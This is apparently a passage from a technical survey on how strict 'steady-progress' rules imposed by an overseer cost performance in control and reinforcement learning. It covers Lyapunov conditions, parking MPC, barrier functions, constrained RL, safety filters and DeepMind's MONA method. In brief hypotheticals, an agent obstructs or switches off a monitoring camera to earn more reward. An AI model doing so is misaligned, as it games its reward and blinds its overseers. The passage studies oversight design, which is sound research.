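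The condition thus implies a window rule of M steps and often also a rise budget. Since V is never negative, each term of the average must be smaller than V(x₀), so V(xᵢ) stays below M/σᵢ times V(x₀). With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, for instance, V may rise to almost five times its starting value after one step but must be below 1.25 times that value after two. If a step's weight is zero, V has no such limit at that step.

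The averaging condition on V can also be understood as a strict rule on a different measure, W. For two steps with fixed weights σ₁ and σ₂ that average 1, let W(x₀) = V(x₀) + (σ₂/2)V(x₁). From one step to the next, W changes by (σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂))/2 − V(x₀). The averaging condition requires this change to be negative, so W falls at every step even when V rises. An overseer could therefore apply the strict rule to W, provided someone can predict V one step ahead.

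### A stable controller that the test misses

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) illustrates the benefit of the looser condition with a system whose state is a single number x. The controller picks a number u, and the next state is 2x + u, so without control the state doubles at every step. Each step costs x² + u². A cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a smaller γ gives future costs less weight.

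The best controller for a given discount factor γ sets u to a fixed negative multiple of x. A low γ gives future costs little weight, so the controller saves effort now and lets the state grow, by about 22% per step at γ = 0.25. At γ = 1/3, the best choice is u = −x and the state never changes. The system is stable for every higher γ, and at γ = 0.5 the state shrinks by about 28% per step.

Long and colleagues prove stability without working out the controller's behaviour. They start from the value function, the total discounted cost still to come. Because of discounting, this total does not have to fall in general, so the method adds a correction term and checks a set of inequalities. The one-step version, from earlier work by Postoyan and colleagues, certifies the controller only for a discount factor γ above 0.8090. With a two-step average and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, Long and colleagues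 report a certificate for every γ above 0.6229, and longer windows bring the limit closer to 1/3.

The difference between 0.8090 and 0.6229 reflects how much less the one-step method can prove. The controller behaves the same whichever test an engineer applies, and in this example it never makes a detour. The value function is a multiple of x², so it falls at every step for every γ above 1/3. The one-step method cannot prove this for the whole range because its inequalities have to hold for every possible action, including ones the controller would never choose, and because they replace the discounted cost with a larger undiscounted one. An overseer who rejected every controller without a certificate would therefore reject some good controllers that make no detours.

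The figure of 0.6229 needs rechecking, however, because the two-step inequalities as printed appear to contain a sign error. With weights of 0 and 2, they would certify the controller at γ = 0.05, even though the state nearly doubles at each step there.

### Learned controllers and certified regions

The same researchers also tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One controller swings a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to build momentum. Another does the same with a pole on a moving cart. For each controller, they trained one neural network to correct the value function and another to choose the weights, with windows of 15 steps for the pendulum and 20 for the cart.

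The averaged condition held at all 10,000 random test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart, while V rose and fell, but random tests cannot rule out exceptions at untested states. The tests also left out a small area around the target, because learned controllers often settle near it instead of exactly on it. Since there was no one-step test of the same controllers, it isn't clear how much of the success came from the averaging.

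A second set of experiments does include that comparison. Here, Long and colleagues trained the controller and V together, then used a formal verifier to prove stability throughout a region of starting states. The table gives the size of this region in each system's own units.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
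| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

With three steps, the certified region more than doubled for the pendulum and grew by about 10% for the other two systems. Part of the gain may come from better controllers, since each window length had its own controller. Verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states at once.

The larger region gives a weaker guarantee in one respect. A system inside the region never leaves it under the one-step condition, but under the averaged condition it may leave for a step or two before returning. The verifier does check that it stays within a larger box. The pendulum's two-step weights were 0.4 and 1.6, so the condition on its own would let V reach almost five times the region's limit after one step. An engineer who drew the region to keep the pendulum away from something fragile could not rely on the pendulum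 staying inside it at every step.

### Parking beside the slot

In parking, the choice of measure changes what the vehicle does. Model predictive control is a common method for such tasks. The controller predicts the effects of possible actions over a fixed period, chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, carries out its first part and then plans again. The cost is usually quadratic, a sum of squared errors in position and angle plus the squared control inputs.

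Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues simulated a small car that stood 20 cm to one side of its target, already pointing the right way (*Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, 2022). With the quadratic cost and a planning period of 15 seconds, the car never started to move. With a cost designed for the car's geometry and the other settings unchanged, it parked within 15 seconds, with a sideways error of less than a ten-billionth of a millimetre.

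The car's wheels cannot roll sideways, so it has to drive back and forth while steering to shift sideways. Small movements of size s shift it by only about s³, so in suitable units, correcting a sideways error of 0.001 takes movements of about 0.1. The squared error of those movements is about 0.01, while the squared sideways error is only 0.000001. Over any fixed planning period, the manoeuvre therefore adds more squared error than it removes when the car is close enough to the target. Rosenfelder and colleagues proved that, however long the period, there are starting states arbitrarily close to the target from which the car will never move.

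A quadratic cost is more lenient than the strict rule because it lets the controller increase the error now to reduce it later in the period. The strict rule, applied to the total squared error, would forbid the car's first move, since driving and turning the wheels both raise the total.

The tailored cost function raises lengthwise and steering errors to the twelfth power, heading errors to the sixth and sideways errors to the fourth. A movement of size s then adds about s¹² to the cost, about as much as the sideways error of s³ that it corrects.

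A vehicle can start moving towards its target and still stop short of it. Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control*, simulated a two-part vehicle with a joint in the middle, starting 2 metres behind its target and 1 metre to the side. With a quadratic cost function, it made almost no further progress after about 20 seconds. After 100 seconds it was still 37 cm away lengthwise and 13 degrees off in heading, with its joint bent by 34 degrees. With a tailored cost function, it came within a millimetre of the target after 52.25 seconds, and the total predicted cost fell throughout. The comparison covers one starting position and one set of weights.

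Krendelsberger and colleagues also show that, near the target, a suitable root of the tailored cost matches the shortest distance the vehicle could drive, up to constant factors. This distance is the counterpart of walking distance on the wall grid. Their recipe covers many kinds of vehicle, but it guarantees success only from nearby starting states and with a long enough planning period.

Some measures of progress for parking need no planning ahead. *Nonholonomic Robot Parking by Feedback* (2025) constructs Lyapunov functions for a wheeled robot by combining its distance from the target with the angles at which the robot faces and approaches the target. In *Global Exponential Stabilization of the Kinematic Bicycle Model of a Car* (2026), a smooth steering formula in similar coordinates parks a car that starts directly to one side of the target, and the car follows a path much like a human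 driver's.

### Keeping the simple measure and loosening the rule

Flexible-step control, which Fürnsinn and colleagues built on the averaged condition, keeps the plain squared distance. Their test system is abstract, with a state of four numbers, but it is hard to steer for the same kind of reason that a car is.

Suppose the first three numbers are 0 and the fourth is 1, so the squared distance is 1. The fourth number drifts up to 1.1 on the next step whatever the controller does, even if it does nothing. The squared distance therefore rises to at least 1.21, and no action satisfies the strict rule. A good plan is to push the second number up to 0.5, which raises the squared distance to 1.46, and then push it back to 0. The return push also lowers the fourth number to 0.96, which brings the squared distance down to 0.9216.

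The full controller plans ten steps ahead. It requires the average squared distance over steps three to six to be less than about 45% of the present value and sets no limit on the other steps. It carries out each plan up to its lowest point, then plans again. In the reported run, the first plan lasted six steps and the second nine, and all four numbers went to zero. For comparison, Fürnsinn and colleagues ran a standard controller that always carried out ten steps and penalized the squared distance at the end of each plan. With penalty weights of 22, 480 and 1,920, the state never settled at zero, and larger penalties only damped the oscillations.

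Flexible-step control still needs a suitable measure. *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard, 2024) gives a systematic way to construct one for linear systems. The method also works for some systems that switch between several modes and have no single quadratic measure that falls at every step in every mode.

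### Halting behind an obstacle

A robot that must approach a target and also avoid an obstacle can halt behind the obstacle, much like the agent behind the wall. In a common design, one condition asks the robot to lower V. Another uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the obstacle's edge, and forbids any action that would take it below zero. At each moment the controller picks the smallest action that satisfies both. If they conflict, safety wins and the requirement to lower V gives way. (Safety filters in reinforcement learning use similar barriers.)

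In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed that this design can create resting points on the obstacle's edge. In the simplest case, where the robot can move freely in any direction, they occur where the direction that lowers V fastest points straight into the obstacle. If the edge curves less sharply there than the contour lines of V, nearby robots converge to the point.

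In their example, the target is at (0,0) and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred on (0,3). The measure is V = 3x₁² + ½x₂², so errors to the left or right count six times as much as errors up or down. Robots coming from above stop at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), and even one that started well to the side, at (4,4), never reached the target. V is about 10.1 at the top and must rise to about 12.2 before the robot can get round the obstacle, so a rise budget of a little over 2 would be enough. If errors in both directions counted equally, V would fall as soon as the robot slid off the top, and only a robot arriving exactly head-on would get stuck.

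In this example, the trap comes from the measure as much as from the obstacle, so Reis and colleagues let the controller rotate V around the target when the robot nears the edge. The downhill direction then no longer points straight into the obstacle. In their simulations, every robot reached the target. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) instead chooses the controller's settings so that unwanted resting points disappear or lie close to the target. But removing resting points does not guarantee that a robot reaches the target. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) describes robots that keep circling near a concave obstacle and never move far enough away to get past it.

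No smooth rule that chooses the robot's direction from its position can guide it around an obstacle to the target from every starting point. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) relies on a topological result that applies to any continuous motion around an obstacle of limited size. If the robot never enters the obstacle, at least one starting point outside it fails to lead to the target. For the round obstacle, the failing points could be a single line directly behind it, where going left and going right are equally good.

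Navigation functions, which Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon introduced around 1990, come as close as this result allows. A navigation function has its only minimum at the target and its highest value at the obstacles' edges. Any other level points are saddles, like mountain passes, and *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation* (2021) notes that the starting points leading to them have zero area. A robot that always moves downhill therefore follows the strict rule, avoids collisions and reaches the target from almost every starting point.

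The best-known navigation function divides the distance to the target by a term that also depends on the distances to all the obstacles, with an exponent k that the designer sets. It works for round obstacles if k is large enough. Other shapes must meet further conditions. If they don't, a local minimum can appear on the side of the obstacle facing away from the target, according to *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019). *Conformal Navigation Transformations with Application to Robot Navigation in Complex Workspaces* (2022) notes that every connected, bounded space with smooth edges has a navigation function, but that nobody has an efficient way to construct one in general.

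### What the looser conditions require

To approve an action under the averaged condition, an overseer needs a model of the system that can predict V for the next M steps instead of only the next one. Fürnsinn and colleagues assume an exact model and no disturbances. Their controller measures the state only when it makes a new plan, so it may carry out up to ten steps on predictions alone. Someone must also choose M, and Long and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the smallest window that works for a given system. They also have not tried their method on machines as complicated as humanoid robots.

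An overseer who approves a detour and then halts it halfway can leave the system further from its target than if the detour had never begun. In the two-step example with four numbers, if something stops the controller after its first push and it does nothing on the second step, the squared distance reaches about 1.71. If the controller had done nothing on either step, it would have been about 1.46.

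## Reinforcement learning theory: how large the loss can be

On the wall grid, the strict rule made the agent lose the whole value of the task, so no smaller bound on the loss can hold for every task and every measure. Reinforcement learning researchers have instead worked out the loss for particular kinds of constraint, reward and agent. Most of the constraints they study are looser than a steady-progress rule, and some cause no loss in the long run.

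### Which constraints allow a detour

The standard framework for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the loop of states, actions and rewards from the first section, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version also assigns a cost to each step and sets a budget for the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the budget.

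Let the cost of a step be the change in the monitored measure. An agent that takes one step back and then two steps forward has costs of 1, −1 and −1. Three constraints, each with a limit of zero, apply to this sequence as follows.

| Constraint | Calculation | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | Allowed |
| Cost at most 0 at every step | The first cost is 1 | Forbidden |
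| Sum of the positive costs at most 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | Forbidden |

A budget on the total cost allows the detour because the later gains cancel the early setback. A limit on the cost of each step is the strict steady-progress rule. Limiting the sum of only the positive costs has the same effect when the limit is zero. When the limit is 1, however, the per-step rule lets the measure rise by 1 repeatedly, while the limit on the sum allows only one such rise in the whole task.

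On the wall grid, every 8-move route to the goal contains exactly two moves that raise the measure, so a limit of 2 on the sum of positive costs allows all these routes. The limit also stops an agent from alternating between 4 and 5 forever, which a rise budget of 1 cannot do.

In practice, most designers use costs that are never negative, such as the number of collisions. Costs within a run then cannot cancel each other out, and the budget is the total cost the agent may incur per run, averaged over runs. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs is within the rules.

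Cancellation can also happen between training episodes. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, study a learner that must keep a safety signal at or above a threshold α, so here higher is better. If V_t is the expected total of the signal in episode t, their "strong" violation over T episodes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,[\alpha - V_t]_+ ,$$

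where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A learner that falls short by 1 in one episode and exceeds the threshold by 1 in each of the next two has a strong violation of 1. The ordinary sum would be −1 and would hide the unsafe episode. Within an episode, however, only the total counts, so the agent can still take a detour. The ban on cancellation restricts how the system learns and leaves the shape of its plans alone.

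The loss from learning under such a constraint is usually measured as regret, the total reward lost during training compared with always using the best allowed policy. Zuo and colleagues also count regret without cancellation. Their algorithm tightens the threshold by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the learner gathers data. Total violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts, while regret grows at most in proportion to T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Three earlier methods guarantee regret and violation that both grow with √T. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and √T is 1,000.

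That factor of a hundred overstates how much safety slows learning. Both figures are upper limits that leave out constants, and the slower method also guarantees that its latest policy approaches the best one. The three faster methods guarantee this only for an average of all the policies they tried.

### Rewarding progress and charging for setbacks

Instead of forbidding setbacks, a designer can pay the agent for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong, as it did with the bicycle that rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are harmless. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

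$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, as in the control theory section. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential Φ of each state in the middle of the run appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two terms cancel. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The first is the same for every policy. The last shrinks to zero through discounting if the task never ends and Φ is bounded, but if the task ends, the designer has to set Φ to zero in every final state. The bonus then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

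On the wall grid, let the potential be 0.1 times the number of cells by which the measure has fallen below 4. With no discounting, each move towards the goal adds 0.1 to the bonus and each move away subtracts 0.1. An 8-move route round the wall has six moves towards the goal and two away, so its total bonus is 0.4. Longer routes to the goal also total 0.4, so the bonus cannot change which route is best.

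The bonus could still change whether the trip is worth making, because the potential at the goal is 0.4 instead of zero. If the wall extends nine cells either side of the centre line, the trip takes 24 moves and returns −0.2, so the agent should stay at home. A bonus of 0.4 would make the trip look worthwhile. The designer can prevent this by setting the final potential to zero, which takes back the accumulated bonus when the task ends.

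Now suppose the designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward for each move that raises the measure and adds nothing back when the measure falls again, so the penalties no longer cancel. With the original wall, the route round it has two such moves and returns 0.6 − 2p. If p is above 0.3, the best policy is to stand still, and the agent loses the same 0.6 as under the strict rule. If p is smaller, the agent walks round the wall as before. With the longer wall of three cells either side, the route has four rising moves and returns 0.4 before penalties, so a penalty just over 0.1 is enough to deter the agent.

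The reverse mistake is to reward progress and ignore setbacks. If each move closer earns 0.15 and moving away carries no extra penalty, an agent can step between (0,0) and (1,0) forever, gaining 0.05 on each round trip. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that any such bonus can lead the agent away from the best policy in some task, though not necessarily in every task, as the small penalties above show.

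A potential-based bonus can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is, which the learner then corrects from experience.

But a bonus that doesn't change which policy is optimal keeps that policy optimal even when it is harmful. If obstructing the camera and then scoring twice is the most rewarding plan without the bonus, it remains so with the bonus. To rule out such plans through the reward, a designer has to use penalties that don't cancel out, which can also deter useful detours.

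### How much a greedy agent can lose

Many agents choose their steps with the help of a value estimate, which predicts the return still to come from each state. (Higher is better for value estimates.) A greedy agent takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If the estimate is wrong by at most e in any state, then, by a result of Singh and Yee that Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, restate, the agent's return falls short of the best possible by at most

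$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent makes a bad choice when it overrates the result of one action and underrates the result of a better one. Each error is at most e and concerns the next state, whose value is discounted by γ, so a single choice loses at most 2γe. If every choice is this bad, the discounted losses add up to 2γe(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 18e.

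Looking further ahead helps, because the agent then relies on exact calculation for the first H steps and uses the estimate only for what comes after them. With an exact model of the world and a perfect search over plans, Sikchi and colleagues' bound becomes

$$\frac{2\gamma^H e}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

At γ = 0.9 and ten steps of look-ahead, this is about 1.07e. The formula holds for an agent that carries out all H steps of its plan before replanning. Sikchi and colleagues state it for an agent that replans after every step, and for such an agent it can fail.

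To see why, imagine a road with a series of junctions. At each one, the agent can leave the road for free, after which it gains and loses nothing more, or pay a toll of 1.6 to reach the next junction. The best policy is to leave at once. Suppose the value estimate is 1 too high for the first place beyond each exit and 1 too low for the second. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares leaving now, which ends at the underrated place, with paying once and then leaving, which ends at the overrated place. At γ = 0.9, the errors raise the estimated value of paying, relative to leaving, by 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, slightly more than the toll. So the agent pays, then replans at each new junction and pays again. Its total loss is 1.6/(1 − 0.9) = 16, although the formula gives a maximum of only 8.5.

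An agent that looks H steps ahead and replans at every step loses at most 2γ^H e/(1−γ). Looking H steps ahead is equivalent to acting greedily on an improved estimate whose error is at most γ^(H−1)e. Substituting that error into the one-step formula gives the limit. The table shows both limits at γ = 0.9, as multiples of e.

| Steps of look-ahead | Agent completes each plan | Agent replans after every step |
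|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 7.0 |

Completing each plan gives the better guarantee only because the model is exact. Sikchi and colleagues also include a term for errors in the model, which build up over the steps of a plan. They conclude that look-ahead helps when the value estimate is less accurate than the model.

None of these limits applies directly to a steady-progress rule, because a greedy agent may make the measure worse, and an agent under the rule need not choose the action that looks best by the measure. On the wall grid, suppose a greedy agent estimates the value of each cell as 1 minus 0.05 times the grid distance. It steps to (1,0), finds the wall in front of it, steps back, and repeats this forever, losing 0.05 per move. With no discounting, its loss has no limit, whereas an agent that follows the strict rule and stands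 still loses 0.6. (With six steps of look-ahead, the greedy agent would see that it can reach a measure of 2 on the far side, and it would walk round the wall.) With a perfect estimate, a greedy agent loses nothing, but an agent under the rule can still lose by standing still, which the rule allows under any measure. The greedy limit does cap the detour loss in one situation, when the greedy agent's steps never break the rule, because the best policy under the rule must then do at least as well.

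The one-step limit is also a worst case, and the loss in an ordinary task may be much smaller. For example, if the estimate is too high by exactly e in every state, the greedy agent makes the same choices as it would with a perfect estimate and loses nothing, although the limit at γ = 0.9 is still 18e. Large errors also do little harm in states where one action is clearly best. A designer who knows only the size of the largest error therefore cannot tell whether the loss will be near zero or near the limit.

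### Safety filters that cost nothing

A safety filter checks each action that an agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce performance compared with the best safe policy, although many researchers have assumed that such filters must reduce performance.

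Failure states are those the agent must never enter, such as collisions. In some other states, failure can no longer be avoided, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. Removing both kinds of state leaves the largest set in which the agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter replaces every action that might take the agent out of this set and leaves all other actions unchanged.

An agent acting through a perfect filter can therefore behave in any way that is safe, and only in those ways, so the filter causes no loss compared with the best safe behaviour. Under the theorem, any learning method guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy in ordinary tasks of this kind will also find one with the filter in place. The agent stays safe throughout training and doesn't need to know that the filter exists.

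A steady-progress rule can fail both halves of the definition. Moving from (0,0) to (0,1) on the wall grid endangers nobody, so a perfect filter would allow it, but the strict rule forbids it. The rule also lets the agent reach a camera switch at (1,0), which a perfect filter would prevent if it counted switching off the camera as a failure. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that confining an agent to an overly restrictive set may hurt its performance.

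A designer could declare any rise in the measure a failure. The theorem would then hold, but it would guarantee only that the agent does as well as possible among policies that never raise the measure. On the wall grid, the best such policy has a return of zero. The detour loss compares the agent with policies that break the rule, which the theorem doesn't cover. For the same reason, even a perfect filter lowers the return when the most rewarding plan is dangerous.

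In experiments with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues used two approximate filters. One simulated the car's future at each step and accepted an action only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. This filter allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either of two tasks. On the first task, driving to a goal among pillars, the car did as well as one trained without a filter. On the second, circling at speed inside a walled square, it did better and learned faster, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time on crashes. In the goal task, the reward for each step was proportional to the decrease in distance to the goal, so the car lost little except time by driving round a pillar. A filter that blocked every increase in distance could have stopped the car at the pillar.

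A good filter is harder to build than to describe. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing the safe set do not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and their car had more than 40 observations. They trained neural networks to approximate the filter, and the version that relied only on a network's output allowed some violations. The designer must also specify in advance what counts as a failure, and a steady-progress rule appeals most to overseers who cannot do that.

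The loss also depends on when the filter is introduced. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) reports that filters often degrade performance when added only after training, and that training with the filter lets the controller learn to account for it. An agent trained to walk round the wall and then placed under the strict rule would keep trying to step up to (0,1). If each blocked attempt still incurred the 0.05 penalty, the agent would lose more than the 0.6 that the best policy under the rule loses.

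### Progress rules on training updates

When the rule applies to training updates, the monitored measure can be the expected safety cost of the current policy. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used method from 2017, does more than forbid this cost from rising. While the policy is unsafe, CPO ignores the task reward and requires each update to reduce the cost as much as possible within a limit on how far one update may change the policy.

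In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show how this can leave an agent with a permanently worse policy. In their example, the agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, where one action earns the reward and the other is unsafe. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action. An untrained agent sometimes takes the unsafe one, and the fastest way to reduce the expected cost is to take it less often and also to enter less often. Each update is limited in how much it can change the policy, so it can shrink a probability but never make it zero. The expected cost therefore never reaches zero, and CPO never starts optimizing for reward. As a result, the probability of entering never rises above its starting value, and an agent that starts by entering half the time never earns more than half of the best return.

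SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction, such as three quarters, of the largest possible reduction in cost, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, an ideal version reaches the lowest possible cost and, in the limit, the highest reward available at that cost. The cost never rises from one update to the next. A steady-progress rule on updates therefore need not cause any long-run loss.

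This works because policies can be blended. If a safer policy exists, an update can lower the cost immediately by mixing a little of it into the current one, so the updates cannot get stuck in a local minimum. An agent at a wall, however, cannot blend its position with one on the far side. The proof also assumes that each update searches all nearby policies exactly, which no practical method can do for a large neural network.

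The practical version follows estimated gradients. Wagner and colleagues compared it with CPO and other methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each and a required fraction of 0.75. The table gives the average reward, counting runs with any violation as zero, and the share of runs without a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO: reward, safe runs | CPO: reward, safe runs |
|---|---|---|
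| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 0.96, 99% |
| Point Push | 0.33, 79% | −1.2, 77% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −1.3, 93% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | −1.3, 86% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | −0.73, 82% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860, 100% | 880, 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 98% | −3.8, 99% |

On Car Circle, Point Push and Swimmer Velocity, requiring less progress on safety gave much more reward at about the same level of safety. On Car Push and the two Goal tasks, CPO was safer by 16 to 22 percentage points, so it traded some of its lost reward for safety. On Hopper Velocity, there was almost no difference. The two methods also differ in other details, so the required fraction may not explain the whole gap. But when Wagner and colleagues varied the fraction between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values gave more safety and less reward along a nearly straight line.

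They also tried loosening the competing methods by allowing a fixed cost of 15 per run. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, rewards rose modestly. Requiring slower progress worked better here than permitting a fixed amount of harm.

*SafeMPO* similarly improves a policy's safety in increments instead of forcing the policy straight into the safe region, and its theory guarantees that the policy eventually gets there. In constrained test environments, even its simplest version matched or beat carefully tuned alternatives.

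Stricter methods require every policy produced during training to be safe. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) start from a safe policy and choose updates that keep it safe with a set level of confidence, so an engineer can stop training at any moment and use the result. Their method approaches a policy that no small permitted change would improve, but this may not be the best safe policy. Ordinary gradient methods have the same weakness, so the safety requirement is not the only cause. Each update also needs many trial runs. The number grows with the inverse square of a margin, so halving the margin quadruples the runs. This margin depends on how far the policy is from the safety limit and how large the update is.

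With too little data, a rule that requires proof of improvement can stop learning altogether. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), an agent had to balance a pole on a cart while staying near a target. The method that required a guarantee learned more steadily than an ordinary one, but the ordinary method reached its best performance sooner when its learning rate was well chosen. With small samples, the method that required a guarantee made no updates. Better policies existed and the rule allowed them, but the method could not establish with enough confidence that any update would help.

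### Staying close to a baseline while learning

A company with a working system may accept some experiments with a new one as long as results don't suffer much. Conservative exploration formalises this: the learner knows a baseline policy and must never perform significantly worse during training than the baseline would have.

The word "significantly" is necessary. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learner can guarantee that the reward it actually collects will never fall below the baseline's, since even the best policy can have bad luck. A strict steady-progress rule that applies to every run has the same problem in a random world, because one unlucky event can make even the best policy break it.

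Most methods build up a budget by following the baseline and then use it for experiments. Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 1 per episode and the learner's total must never fall below 90% of what the baseline would have earned so far. The budget is the learner's reward above that minimum. After nine episodes with the baseline, the learner can run one experiment that earns nothing, because its total will be 9 when the baseline would have earned 10. If it finds a policy that earns 1.5 per episode, its budget grows by 0.6 per episode instead of 0.1. This resembles a rise budget that refills over time.

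Caution slows learning, and Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 that some of this delay is unavoidable. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives their lower bound on regret. Apart from constant factors, any such learner must in the worst case lose at least

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} \;+\; \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$$

over K episodes of H steps, in a task with S states and A actions. Δ₀ is the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best policy, and κ is the shortfall from the baseline that the designer tolerates. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning. The second is the price of caution, and it doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

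The one-time loss can still be large. With ten steps, ten states, four actions, a baseline that falls short by 1 per episode and a tolerance of 0.1, the second term is about 364,000, and the first term stays smaller until about 3.3 million episodes have passed. Raising the tolerance to 0.5 cuts the second term to about 53,000. As the tolerance approaches zero, the one-time loss grows without limit. A learner with no tolerance may have to keep following the baseline forever, just as the agent on the grid has to stay behind the wall.

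The bound also applies when the learner must stay near the baseline in every episode, because that requirement is stricter than one on the running total. A learner under the stricter requirement cannot use gains from earlier good episodes to offset a bad one.

Methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly can achieve similar growth rates. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of training time, for both discrete and continuous parameters. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) also bounds the regret in continuous problems and shows that, with high probability, the learner never breaks the baseline condition. Its method uses data from policies the learner has already run to estimate how a new one would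 perform before trying it.

An experiment can keep causing losses after the learner returns to the baseline policy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a different policy may lead to states from which even the baseline performs badly for a while. The learner therefore has to allow for losses during the recovery as well as during the experiment.

How often the overseer checks also affects the size of the loss. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) studies a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks from a set of options with unknown payoffs. If the overseer checks the running total only every few days, the learner can fall behind and catch up before the next check. The paper proves that the baseline condition affects regret less as checks become rarer, until the guarantee matches that of a learner with no such condition.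 As with a window rule, the overseer may then not learn of a shortfall until the next check.

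## Experiments with agents trained only on steps an overseer approves

The greedy agents of the previous section choose each step by adding its immediate reward to an estimate of what will follow. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed training AI agents in a similar way, with an overseer supplying the estimate. They call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Unlike a steady-progress rule, MONA doesn't require any number to improve at every step. But it steers the agent towards plans that make sense to the overseer, so the agent can perform worse when a good plan looks pointless at first.

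### What the agent learns to maximise

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step in the light of all the rewards that come after it. In state sᵢ, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

The number of steps whose rewards count in this sum is the optimisation horizon, and here it covers the rest of the task. MONA cuts the horizon to a single step and puts the overseer's judgement in place of the later rewards:

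$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The term r^I is the immediate reward from the task, such as the −0.05 for a move on the wall grid. The term r^A is the approval, the overseer's prediction of how much the step will help.

Suppose the overseer of the wall grid knows the way round the wall and sets the approval for each move to the return still available after it. At (1,0), the local minimum in front of the wall, moving up to (1,1) reduces the return by 0.05 and leaves six moves to the goal. The approval is 0.70, so the move scores 0.65. Going back to (0,0) scores 0.55 and stopping scores 0, so the agent learns to move up, although this increases the grid distance from 3 to 4. Starting from (0,0), it earns the full 0.6. If the overseer instead believes that the wall has no end, it expects no return from any cell in front of it. Every move there then scores −0.05, so the agent learns to stand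 still and loses the same 0.6 as under the strict rule.

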